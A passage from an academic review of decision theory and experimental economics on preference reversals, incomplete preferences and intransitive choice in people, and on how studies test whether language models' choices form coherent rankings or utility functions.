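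Even a weak effect is a problem for tests of coherence, because a person who remembers every earlier choice and wants to be consistent will never violate transitivity, even if the first choice was arbitrary. This explanation does not apply directly to Mazeika and colleagues' results. They put each question to the model in a separate prompt, so it could not remember its earlier answers. The agreement between those answers must come from the network itself or from the wording that all the prompts share.

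### Do people discover their preferences with practice?

Plott, whose own experiment had failed to remove the reversals, later gave the best-known defense of stable preferences. His discovered preference hypothesis, set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), describes rationality as a process in which people learn to act on coherent preferences they already have. An unfamiliar task can hide these preferences, but with good incentives and enough experience, people make considered choices that reflect them. On this view, a reversal by someone new to the bets is evidence of inexperience.

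Market experiments offer some support. Chu and Chu (1990) reported in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* that reversals fade in such settings. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, compared individual pricing with a second-price auction, in which another participant's bid sets the price the winner faces. Reversals appeared in the first round, with or without financial incentives. After five rounds with immediate feedback, people's bids were generally consistent with their choices, and the predicted reversals were no more common than the opposite kind.

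Individual pricing, under a random-offer rule like the one with the roulette wheel, gave results similar to the auction's at first, but the two had diverged by the fifth repetition. So repetition alone does not seem to be enough, and something about the auction matters. The auction may show people that their prices were mistakes, as Plott's hypothesis requires. It may also teach them what other people bid, in which case they could be learning a price instead of discovering a preference. Ariely and colleagues found evidence against discovery. They conclude that experience with a good does not reduce the anchor's influence, and that markets do not necessarily reduce it either.

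### Asking language models for prices

Several systems now ask a language model how much a user would pay for things and act on a utility function fitted to the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether any such function could fit the answers. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of what a user wants in a flight, apartment or hotel. In some questions, they asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. In others, they presented two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

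The two types of answer should be consistent. Suppose the model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $360, and up to $450 for one listed at $380. The first flight leaves the user $40 better off and the second $70, so the second flight's price could rise by $30 before the user became indifferent between them. If the model's answer to the paired question is instead that the second flight's price would have to fall by $20, the two methods recommend different flights.

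Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation would mostly cancel out. Depending on the model, the two methods differed by more than chance in 42 to 88 percent of the 48 comparisons. They led to clearly opposite recommendations in 2 to 12.5 percent, so the disagreements were usually about amounts. The researchers also checked whether the paired answers were consistent by comparing a direct answer about two offers with the sum of the answers along a chain of intermediate offers. These disagreements were generally smaller, and almost none reversed the recommendation.

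For flights and apartments, the best possible utility function differed from the average answers by only 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the listed prices. For hotels it differed by 19 to 45 percent, though the hotel questions had a different structure. Qwen 3.6 27B failed the fewest tests but had the worst fit for hotels. Its answers probably varied so much that the tests could not detect the disagreements.

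These results resemble human preference reversals, since pricing one item at a time gives different answers from comparing two. But the models were judging what a described user would pay, not reporting preferences of their own. The fitted utility also assumes that a dollar is worth the same at every price, so a user with a tight budget could violate that assumption without being inconsistent. And because no people answered the same questions, we don't know whether they would have done better.

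Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, come closer to the original contrast between choosing and pricing than Ford and colleagues, who never ask a model simply to pick an option. They asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers and lakes at the cost of a yearly tax. In an earlier round, they had asked four of these models for the highest tax the household should accept.

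Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round of votes, even when the tax was $3,000 a year and the household earned $75,000. But when the question asked for a maximum, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 for a household earning $100,000. GPT-4o mini voted for the $3,000 tax 87 percent of the time but never gave a median maximum above $1,200. One explanation is a tendency to answer yes, which Alexander and Kling could not rule out because they always listed the two answers in the same order. If that is the cause, the votes contain little information about how the model values clean water.

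The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did much better. They supported the tax less often as it rose, and in every test the researchers could score, they valued larger improvements at least as much as smaller ones. But their valuations averaged about four and six times those of people in the original survey. Buchanan and Foster found a similar split in investment choices, where models responded coherently to economic content but also responded to features with no economic meaning. Alexander and Kling point out that a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, could also pass their tests.

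Arbitrary numbers also influence models directly. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models' numerical estimates move toward an anchor, and that a model with low confidence in an accurate answer is still susceptible. This resembles Ariely and colleagues' account, in which an anchor has the most influence when people have no definite value in mind. The comparison is only suggestive, because estimating a fact is different from expressing a preference.

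### Separating construction from discovery

People can learn to be consistent with an arbitrary first answer, so consistent answers after practice would not show whether they discovered their preferences or constructed them. A better experiment would give two random groups different anchors and let both practice with real consequences, without seeing anyone else's prices. Both groups would then value the same goods in a format that neither had practiced. If people discover preferences they already had, the groups should end up with the same average values, and those values should carry over to the new format. Each group's answers could instead become perfectly consistent but stay near its own anchor if people construct their preferences.

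Part of this experiment is easier with language models, because researchers can start the same network afresh with each anchor, while a person can't forget one anchor before seeing the next. The practice would have to take place within a conversation or through further training, since a model learns nothing between separate prompts. Giving a model time to reason is a weaker substitute for practice. When Alexander and Kling let models reason before naming a maximum tax, instead of replying with only a dollar amount, Haiku's answers rose by a factor of 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. The answers therefore depend on how researchers ask for them, but the change alone doesn't show whether reasoning uncovered a value or produced a new one. Alexander and Kling did not ask the two newest models for a maximum, so it is unclear whether those models' prices would agree with their votes.

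## The view that some options are not ranked at all

People can pick one of two options without having any view on how the two compare. Their pick might then change with the wording of the question or the day of the week. A researcher could attribute the change to noise or to the wording, but the person may not rank the two options at all and may have picked one only because they had to.

Gaps are easy to mistake for ties, because a person has no favorite in either case. The small-improvement test can distinguish them. Suppose a person can't decide between a teaching job and a job at a law firm, and the school then offers another $500 a year. If the original jobs were tied, then by transitivity the teaching job with the raise should be better than the law job, since it is better than a job exactly as good as the law job. If the person still can't decide, the original jobs were not tied. The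 test works only if the person clearly values the improvement, and $500 could be too little to notice.

### Preferences without completeness

*Utility Theory Without the Completeness Axiom* (Robert Aumann, 1962) makes the best-known case against requiring completeness. Aumann thought that completeness, like other axioms of utility theory, describes real people badly, but that it is also "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in Cettolin and Riedl, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, 2015). On his view, a person who leaves two options unranked has not necessarily made a mistake.

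Aumann's alternative gives the chooser a set U of utility functions instead of one. As Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarize it, the chooser ranks one gamble at least as high as another only if every function in the set agrees:

$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}[u(p)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(q)] \ \text{ for all } u \in U$$

Someone who is unsure how cautious to be might have two utility functions for money, u(x) = x and u(x) = √x. Under the first, a 50 percent chance of $16 is worth as much as a sure $8, and under the second it is worth as much as a sure $4. The person therefore prefers the gamble to any sure amount below $4 and prefers any sure amount above $8 to the gamble. Between $4 and $8 the two functions disagree, so the person has no ranking. Raising the sure amount from $5 to $6 is an improvement under both functions, but the person still doesn't prefer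 it to the gamble.

These preferences are transitive, but forced choices based on them may not be. The person could take $5 over the gamble on Monday and the gamble over $6 on Tuesday. Since they would always take $6 over $5, their choices form a cycle. Gaps in the ranking can also come from beliefs. In a model by Truman Bewley, the chooser has one utility function but several estimates of the odds, and prefers an option only if it is better under every estimate.

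### Paying to put off a choice

A forced choice can't reveal that someone doesn't rank two options, so Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone choosing. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, describes the choice as between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. Participants could commit at once and earn a small bonus, or decide at a second session a week later. Someone who was indifferent should take the bonus, because either option with the bonus is better than either option without it. Postponing is therefore evidence against indifference, by a version of the small-improvement test. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete", and they measured about as much indecision for riskier lotteries as for safer ones.

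People might also postpone because they expect to know more in a week, for example about how badly they need the money. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem by keeping the delay within a single session. They were testing Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 suggestion that intransitive choices often arise when people force themselves to choose between options they can't compare. Participants saw 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". One person in four won a headset from a randomly drawn menu, and winners who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in one experiment and 50 pence in another.

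About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once. Of everyone who could defer, 71 percent made choices with no contradictions, compared with 57 percent of those who had to choose every time. Much of this difference arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have avoided contradictions by luck, the difference fell from 14 percentage points to about 4.

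Their personality questionnaire provides better evidence. Among people who had to choose from every menu, 70 percent of the most decisive third were fully consistent, compared with 47 percent of the most indecisive third. They all faced the same menus, so deferral can't have produced the difference. A further experiment with money lotteries found no significant overall advantage for people who could defer.

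### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl let people leave a choice to chance instead of delaying it. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen color from one of two urns. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. The mix in urn A was known and went from all red to all black over 21 questions, changing by five balls at a time. In each question, participants could pick an urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device.

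Someone with complete preferences should tick that box at most once, because if urn A with 50 winning balls is exactly as good as urn B, then urn A with 55 must be better. About half of the participants ticked it more than once. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced urn B with a safe payment, hardly anyone ticked the box repeatedly, which suggests that the repeated ticks were not due to indifference to five extra balls.

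A rival explanation is that people like to randomize. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) asked people the same questions several times and found that they often changed their answers and would often pay a small amount to let chance decide. Randomizing can be sensible even for someone with complete preferences. If an urn holds an unknown mix of red and black balls, flipping a coin to decide which color to bet on gives exactly a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever the mix, so a person who dislikes unknown odds could prefer flipping the coin to choosing a color.

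The published version of Cettolin and Riedl's study, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), added a task to separate the two explanations. Participants had to pay a small price if they chose to randomize, on the reasoning that people who like randomizing will pay and people with a gap in their preferences won't. Among the participants who had shown the repeated pattern, about half behaved as if they had incomplete preferences and about a third as if they liked randomizing. The rest fitted both descriptions. Roughly a quarter of all participants therefore showed clear signs of a gap, though a person with only a mild taste for randomizing might also refuse to pay.

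Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, use a method that does not rely on a price. They had 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger, over 12 rounds. In each round, participants could bet on one shape or have the shape picked at random, with odds they set. They also valued each bet separately, by naming the chance of winning that would make a lottery for the same prize as good as the bet. They could give a range instead of a single number, in which case a random draw decided between the bet and any lottery whose chance of winning fell within the range.

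The three answers together show whether complete preferences could explain the randomizing. A person who values both bets at exactly 50 percent and then randomizes is treating them as tied. Someone who gives a range of 45 to 55 percent for both bets and then splits evenly between them does not fit even a very flexible model of complete preferences with a taste for hedging. People randomized in 63 percent of rounds. Of those rounds, 32 percent fitted a tie, 38 percent fitted hedging and 30 percent fitted neither. Halevy and colleagues call the 30 percent a lower bound on incompleteness, because people with incomplete preferences can also make choices that fit the other explanations. Calling it a lower bound is slightly generous, since about 4 of the 30 points come from rounds in which people gave single numbers that fitted no model, and some of those could be mistakes.

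Two of the rounds show the difference between a tie and a gap especially well. One used a pair of squares and the other a pair of rectangles with sides of different lengths. People picked the larger shape about equally often, 58 percent of the time for the squares and 55 percent for the rectangles. But they valued both bets at exactly 50 percent half the time for the squares and only 18 percent of the time for the rectangles, for which they more often gave ranges. The squares looked equal, while the rectangles were hard to compare because people had to weigh height against width. The gap is in people's beliefs about size, since everyone wanted the prize.

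### Asking people directly

In Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment, 639 people compared pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same" or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. To encourage honest answers, the researchers used each person's rankings to predict which of two other gambles the person would prefer, and paid out on the predicted gamble. They left the "don't know" answers out of the prediction.

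Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3 percent of comparisons. So many people have gaps in their preferences, but each has very few in a simple setting like this one. When the researchers told participants the exact odds, the share who answered "don't know" at least once was almost the same, 37 percent, which suggests that most of the gaps came from uncertainty about how much risk to take.

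Participants seem to have understood the difference between the two neutral answers. When the two gambles were identical, 93 percent called them the same and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. When the gambles differed only in an amount that the researchers kept hidden, 36 percent said they didn't know. "Don't know" answers were also more common when the gambles had very different payoffs, while "same" answers were more common when the payoffs were similar.

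The same people compared the same gambles with only the two ranking answers available. They violated transitivity far more often, and gaps and ties accounted for about a third of the violations. They also contradicted 14 percent of the clear preferences they had stated when the other answers were available. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these contradictions reveal gaps people don't know they have, which would leave only 2 percent of participants with complete preferences. The 2 percent figure is weak evidence of such gaps, because if everyone contradicted themselves at random 14 percent of the time, almost everyone would do so at least once in 50 comparisons. The stronger evidence is that the contradictions were concentrated in the questions that drew the most "don't know" answers from other people.

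Forcing people to choose one option also hides ties. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people select as many options as they liked from menus of gift cards. For 100 of them, each person's choices came close to fitting a single ranking, and 83 percent of those rankings contained at least one tie. A researcher who allowed only one selection per menu would have recorded a strict preference each time.

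Gaps probably don't explain every cycle. Models like Aumann's drop completeness and keep transitivity, but *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that violations of both appear together in choices under uncertainty. Theorists have shown that a person could, in principle, have gaps in some places and real cycles in others.

### Confidence and completeness in language models

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a chooser may have "preferential gaps", but their forced-choice prompt gives a model no way to report one. They treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness and measure it by a model's average confidence, which is how consistently it picks the same outcome across repeated answers and both orders of the options. More capable models were more confident, but the researchers add that confidence alone can't show whether the preferences are coherent or "random arrangements".

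A model's low confidence in a choice can come from indifference instead of a gap in its ranking, and a model can also be very confident when it has no reason to prefer either option. Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical investment portfolios labeled A and B. Their index is 1 when a model gives both labels the same probability and 0 when it gives one label all the probability. GPT-4o scored 0.009, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.5 percent for one label, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000.

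Mazeika and colleagues pool answers from both orders of the options, which cancels out a habit of always answering "A". Some researchers take that habit as a sign of indifference. Pooling does not cancel out a habit that depends on content. A model that picks whichever outcome has the longer description would give confident answers in both orders, and those answers would be transitive. If any rule a model follows this reliably counts as a preference, then completeness shows only that the model has some way of answering, not that it has weighed the outcomes. When the pooled answers split evenly, the fitted utilities come out close together or very noisy, whether the model is indifferent between the outcomes or does not rank them.

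Buchanan and Foster's completeness index, the total probability that a model gives to the permitted labels, has a different problem in that it does not show whether a model's ranking has gaps. Several models scored above 0.999, while Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.758. But Llama 3.1 70B also had a perfect score for transitivity, so its low completeness score does not mean that its ranking had many gaps. The missing probability could have gone to formatting, since some models put an asterisk before their answer, or to the start of a refusal, and the index counts both the same way. A high score does not rule out gaps either, because a model can reply with one letter without having a ranking.

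Letting a model decline to choose is an improvement, but the result depends on what declining means. *Mind the Gap* separates "Depends" from "Equal", but "Depends" could mean that the question leaves out relevant information. *Social Priors* gives opting out a fixed utility, which makes it one more option in the ranking, so a model that opts out appears to rank both alternatives low rather than to be unable to compare them. A refusal is even harder to interpret, because post-training can teach a model to decline certain topics regardless of its preferences.

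### Telling a gap from a tie in a model

The small-improvement test would work on language models with little change. Researchers would start with two outcomes, A and B, that a model picks equally often across both orders of presentation. They would then make a slightly better version of each, A+ and B+, and check that the model picks A+ over A and B+ over B, say 95 percent of the time. Finally, they would have the model choose between A+ and B, and between B+ and A.

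If A and B are tied in the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues use, at least one of these last two rates must be 95 percent or higher. Equal choice rates mean that A and B have the same mean utility, so A+ is ahead of both by the same amount, δ. The chance of choosing A+ over B is then

$$P(A^+ \succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_{A^+}^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

and the chance of choosing it over A is the same expression with A's variance in place of B's. If B's variance is no larger than A's, A+ must beat B at least as often as it beats A. If B's variance is larger, the same reasoning applies to B+ and A. Extra noise on one outcome can therefore hide one of the improvements but not both. If both rates stay near 50 percent, the original pair was not a tie with independent noise.

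A gap would explain that result, but so would a model that switches between several complete rankings, with A far ahead in some and B far ahead in others. To tell these apart, researchers could add Nielsen and Rigotti's four answers, in random order, along with their checks, which use identical options, options where one is plainly better, and options with a hidden amount. If the model rates identical options as equal, picks the plainly better option, and answers that it can't rank options when an amount is hidden, it is using the answers as intended. If it also answers that it can't rank A and B, and still does so after either one improves, a gap is the most likely explanation.

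## Are intransitive choices errors or a real pattern?

Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A may have made a mistake, may have changed their ranking between choices, or may really have intransitive preferences. Psychologists have argued over these explanations since 1969, when an experiment seemed to show that some people's preferences are intransitive.

### A rule that produces cycles

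Several earlier experiments had looked for cycles in people's preferences and found none that clearly went beyond chance. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, started with a decision rule that would produce cycles and designed options to suit it. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but doesn't trust small differences in test scores. If two candidates' IQs are within 3 points, the employer hires the more experienced one; otherwise, the one with the higher IQ. Three candidates have IQs of 100, 102 and 104, and those with lower IQs have more experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first, because their IQs differ by 4 points.

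Tversky's gambles worked the same way. Gamble a gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, ending with gamble e, an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The cards stated the prize in figures but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighboring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Someone who ignores small differences in chance will take the larger prize when choosing between neighbors. But the difference in chance between a and e is obvious, and e is worth more on average ($1.83 against $1.46), so the same person may choose e over a.

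Tversky gave eighteen Harvard students a preliminary test and kept the eight whose choices already tended this way. The first student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but a over e only 15 percent. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction. One student described using almost exactly this rule, but when asked whether it could make his choices intransitive, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

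The screening doesn't undermine the result for these eight people, since Tversky collected the main data afterwards, but it does mean the experiment can't show how common cycles are. The cycles also depended on how far apart the gambles' chances of winning were. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when the chances were further apart.

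In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again screened the students, keeping 15 of 36, and set the gaps between applicants' scores to the size that each student seemed to ignore. About 31 percent of the triples were cycles. The rule predicted 30 percent, while the best-fitting transitive preferences predicted 20 percent.

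### Rankings that change

The adviser who always picked the nearest meeting place produced a majority cycle without having cyclic preferences. The table below lists the choices of a similar person, who ranks three options ABC a third of the time, BCA another third and CAB the rest.

| Ranking on the day | A over B? | B over C? | A over C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BCA | No | Yes | No |
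| CAB | Yes | No | No |
| Share of occasions | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

C beats A two times in three, which completes the cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in 1785 for three voters.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore replaced weak stochastic transitivity with the triangle inequality, a condition that any mixture of rankings must satisfy:

$$P(AB) + P(BC) - P(AC) \le 1$$

P(AB) is the probability of choosing A over B. The condition holds because a person who ranks A above B and B above C on some occasion must also rank A above C on that occasion. If A beats B 90 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent of the time, both must happen at least 80 percent of the time, so A must beat C at least that often. The voting example just meets the condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

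A chooser who picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent and A over C 70 percent satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but fails the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* also notes that neither condition implies the other. With up to five options, choice rates that satisfy the triangle inequality for every triple always fit some mixture of rankings.

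Tversky's first participant chose a over d 45 percent of the time, d over e 85 percent and a over e 15 percent. Adding the first two rates and subtracting the third gives 1.15, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 1. Five other triangle inequalities also failed. But with only 20 choices per pair, the standard error of each rate is up to 11 percentage points, and a joint test gives a p-value of 0.34. Six of the eight participants violated at least one inequality, but Regenwetter and colleagues found a statistically significant violation for only one of them. Iverson and Falmagne had shown in 1985 that Tversky's own significance test was wrong. With the correct test, only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant.

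Regenwetter and colleagues then ran the experiment on 18 students without screening them. They used Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, a set with equal average payoffs, and a set with gift certificates for things such as movie rentals and coffee. The students' choices violated the mixture model significantly in two of the 54 combinations of student and gamble set, about as many as chance would produce. But both violations came from the same student and had p-values below 0.01, so this student may be a real exception.

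The researchers estimate that their test would reject 77 percent of alternatives to the mixture model. They drew these alternatives at random from all possible sets of choice rates, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the test would detect a person whose preferences are cyclic only some of the time.

Preferences can change a great deal without being cyclic. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* found this pattern in patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe, using the triangle inequality as its test.

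### Separating slips from changes of mind

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected that choice rates can't settle the question. The rates in the voting example could also come from someone whose preferences are never transitive. Suppose they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on two thirds of occasions, and have the reverse cycle on the rest. Then A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and A beats C one time in three. These rates satisfy the triangle inequality even though every preference pattern is a cycle.

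Someone with a single ranking can also fail the test. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes a person who always ranks A above B and B above C, but mistakenly picks the lower-ranked option in 10 percent of choices between A and B, 10 percent between B and C, and 30 percent between A and C. This person picks the higher-ranked option 90, 90 and 70 percent of the time, the rates that Regenwetter and colleagues had used as their example of a chooser whose rationality is in doubt.

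Birnbaum proposes asking each question twice within a short session. His "true and error" model assumes that a person's real preferences stay fixed during the session but can change before the next one. If the two answers differ, one of them must be a slip. When a person slips on a question with probability e, independently each time, the answers differ with probability

$$2e(1-e)$$

If the answers differ 18 percent of the time, the error rate e is 0.1. Each question can have its own error rate, so the model allows some comparisons to be harder than others.

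Repeated cycles are then strong evidence of a real intransitive preference. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but slips on 10 percent of choices, will choose A over B, B over C and C over A about 8 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). They will do this twice in one session only 0.7 percent of the time. Someone who really has that cycle, and slips equally often, will show it twice in 53 percent of sessions. The method depends on people answering the repeated question afresh. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, a slip will look like a real preference.

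The two sides also disagreed about whether answers to repeated questions are independent. The statistical test for the mixture model assumes they are, as if the person drew a new ranking at random for every choice. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, challenged this assumption and later reported that the data from the 18 students violated it. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, answered that his new tests had unknown false-alarm rates and that the results of those tests did not replicate within participants. Newer data support Birnbaum on this point. In the 2021 experiment, 21 of 22 people tended to change more of their answers between sessions that were further apart, and the trend was significant for 15 of them. Their preferences seem to have drifted over time rather than being redrawn for each choice.

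### Gambles designed to produce cycles

The 2021 experiment used gambles that David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had designed in 2018 to produce cycles. Each gamble has three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10 whatever happens.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

X pays more than Y two times in three, and Y pays more than Z two times in three. Z pays more than X five times in nine, because Z's 27 is larger than every prize in X and its 5 is larger than X's 3. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay the larger prize will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

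Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 people 11 triples like this one and asked every question twice. Birnbaum reanalyzed the answers with the true and error model and estimated that 11 percent of preference patterns were the predicted cycle and 18 percent were the opposite cycle. The evidence for cycles was statistically significant in four of the 11 triples.

Group data can't show whether a few people have cyclic preferences most of the time or many people have them occasionally. Birnbaum therefore had 22 people answer every question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of real cycles at least part of the time. Most of the others made choices consistent with transitivity, and 14 of the 22 showed signs that their preferences had changed between sessions.

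Some people do have cyclic preferences, at least for gambles chosen to bring them out, but the cause is unclear. The cycle that Butler and Pogrebna's theory predicted was less common than the opposite one. Tversky's rule does not seem to be the general explanation either, since Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any rule in that family.

### Does a language model have several rankings?

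Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models may make intransitive choices for much the same reason as the voters in the earlier example. A model learns from text by millions of people with conflicting values, so its answers may mix several rankings, each of them transitive. They tested seven open models on four tasks, using all 1,225 possible pairs of 50 items in each. In the two tasks with correct answers, the models chose which US city has more people and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about what self-driving cars should do in a crash.

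The researchers first tested for a single ranking with noise:

1. They score each item by its average win rate against all the others.
2. They put every triple in order of these scores and measure how far the top item's win rate against the bottom one falls below what strong stochastic transitivity requires. The average over all triples is the model's shortfall.
3. They fit a curve that turns the gap between two items' scores into a choice probability. The curve can have any shape as long as a larger gap never lowers the probability.
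4. They simulate 1,000 sets of choices from this curve and check whether the real shortfall is larger than the simulated ones.

It was larger for almost every model and task. Differences in wording and option order could have caused this, because pooling different prompts can mix different rankings. So the researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and the excess remained. On the Moral Machine dilemmas it was typically between 2.6 and 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations it was 0.02 points, which is statistically significant but too small to matter.

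They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

For each choice, the language model uses ranking k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ, it then decides by a fair coin flip, and otherwise it follows that ranking's scores, θ. The effective number of rankings summarizes the weights πₖ. It is 1 if one ranking has all the weight, 2 if two rankings share it equally, and 1.4 if they split it 90 to 10.

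| Chooser | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
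| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

*The fitting procedure did not converge well.

The human figure of 2.57 comes from three rankings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent. The ranking with the most weight tends to favor sparing children and pregnant women, and the next tends to favor sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking, which resembles the human one with the most weight. But the human answers come from a crowd, so each person could have had just one ranking. The human figure measures disagreement between people, while a model's figure is supposed to measure disagreement within one network.

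A count of five rankings, the most the method allows, is less reliable than lower counts. When the researchers tested the method on simulated choices, it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

The mixture often predicted held-out pairs better than a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. However, the number of rankings didn't reliably predict the size of the violations. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had one ranking and an excess of 7.7 points, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had about four rankings and an excess of 2.1 points. Gemma 4 31B also had a single ranking on the Moral Machine, with an excess of 3.3 points. A single ranking in this model can't violate strong stochastic transitivity, because its choice probabilities depend only on the gap between scores. Something other than a mixture of rankings must therefore be producing at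 least the OLMo and Gemma violations.

### Noise that differs between options

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices under any model with identically distributed noise. Mazeika and colleagues fit a Thurstonian model with unequal variances, which this conclusion does not cover, so the test does not reject their account.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart. For example, Denver is the 19th largest US city, but it is third in two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's fitted rankings, which have a combined weight of 41 percent, and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. The model may switch between rankings, or it may have one ranking in which Denver's position is unusually uncertain. If it switches between two positions, Denver should beat most of the cities in between at about the same rate, whereas if Denver's position is noisy, its win rate should climb steadily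 as its opponents get smaller.

A majority cycle would be stronger evidence against a single ranking. In a Thurstonian model, the option with the higher mean is chosen more than half the time, whatever the variances, so majority choices always form a ranking. GPT-OSS 20B's cycle of the athlete, the executive and the old woman would be evidence against unequal noise as the explanation if it persisted with more samples. But 50 items make 19,600 triples, and a few close comparisons can form cycles by chance. Chawla and colleagues tabulate results for strong stochastic transitivity and a related condition, and a Thurstonian model with unequal variances can violate both.

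### Seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* avoids sampling error by reading choice probabilities directly from five models. Each model had to choose the worse of two acts, described in one sentence each. Each act violated one of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. One question paired a boy who traps and kills stray cats with a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike.

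The researchers made six sets of descriptions, from more to less severe, and presented each set to five models in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of the 60, the majority choices formed a ranking. Random choices would form one only 0.24 percent of the time, so the models' choices were far from random. But only eight sets followed a ranking with at least 90 percent probability on every pair, six of them from GPT-5.2.

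The other 24 sets contained majority cycles, which unequal Thurstonian noise can't explain. Some of these cycles could rest on probabilities very close to 50 percent, but one is harder to dismiss. In both orders, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek failed to rank the same three acts: a staff member talking over a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general saying he would never buy an American product. A random error would be unlikely to recur in two models and two orders.

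Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, but the mixture tested here allows no errors. Rates of 99, 99 and 97 percent fail the test because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 is 1.01, which is above the limit of 1. Some of the eight sets that followed one ranking almost perfectly failed for this reason. The low figure therefore rules out a mixture without errors, but not the explanation that Chawla and colleagues prefer, because the model they fitted includes random choices.

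Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical care fell from first place to second from last. Order can also create a ranking where there is no preference. If the experimenter arranges every pair according to a fixed list, a model that always picks the first option will reproduce that list as a perfectly transitive ranking.

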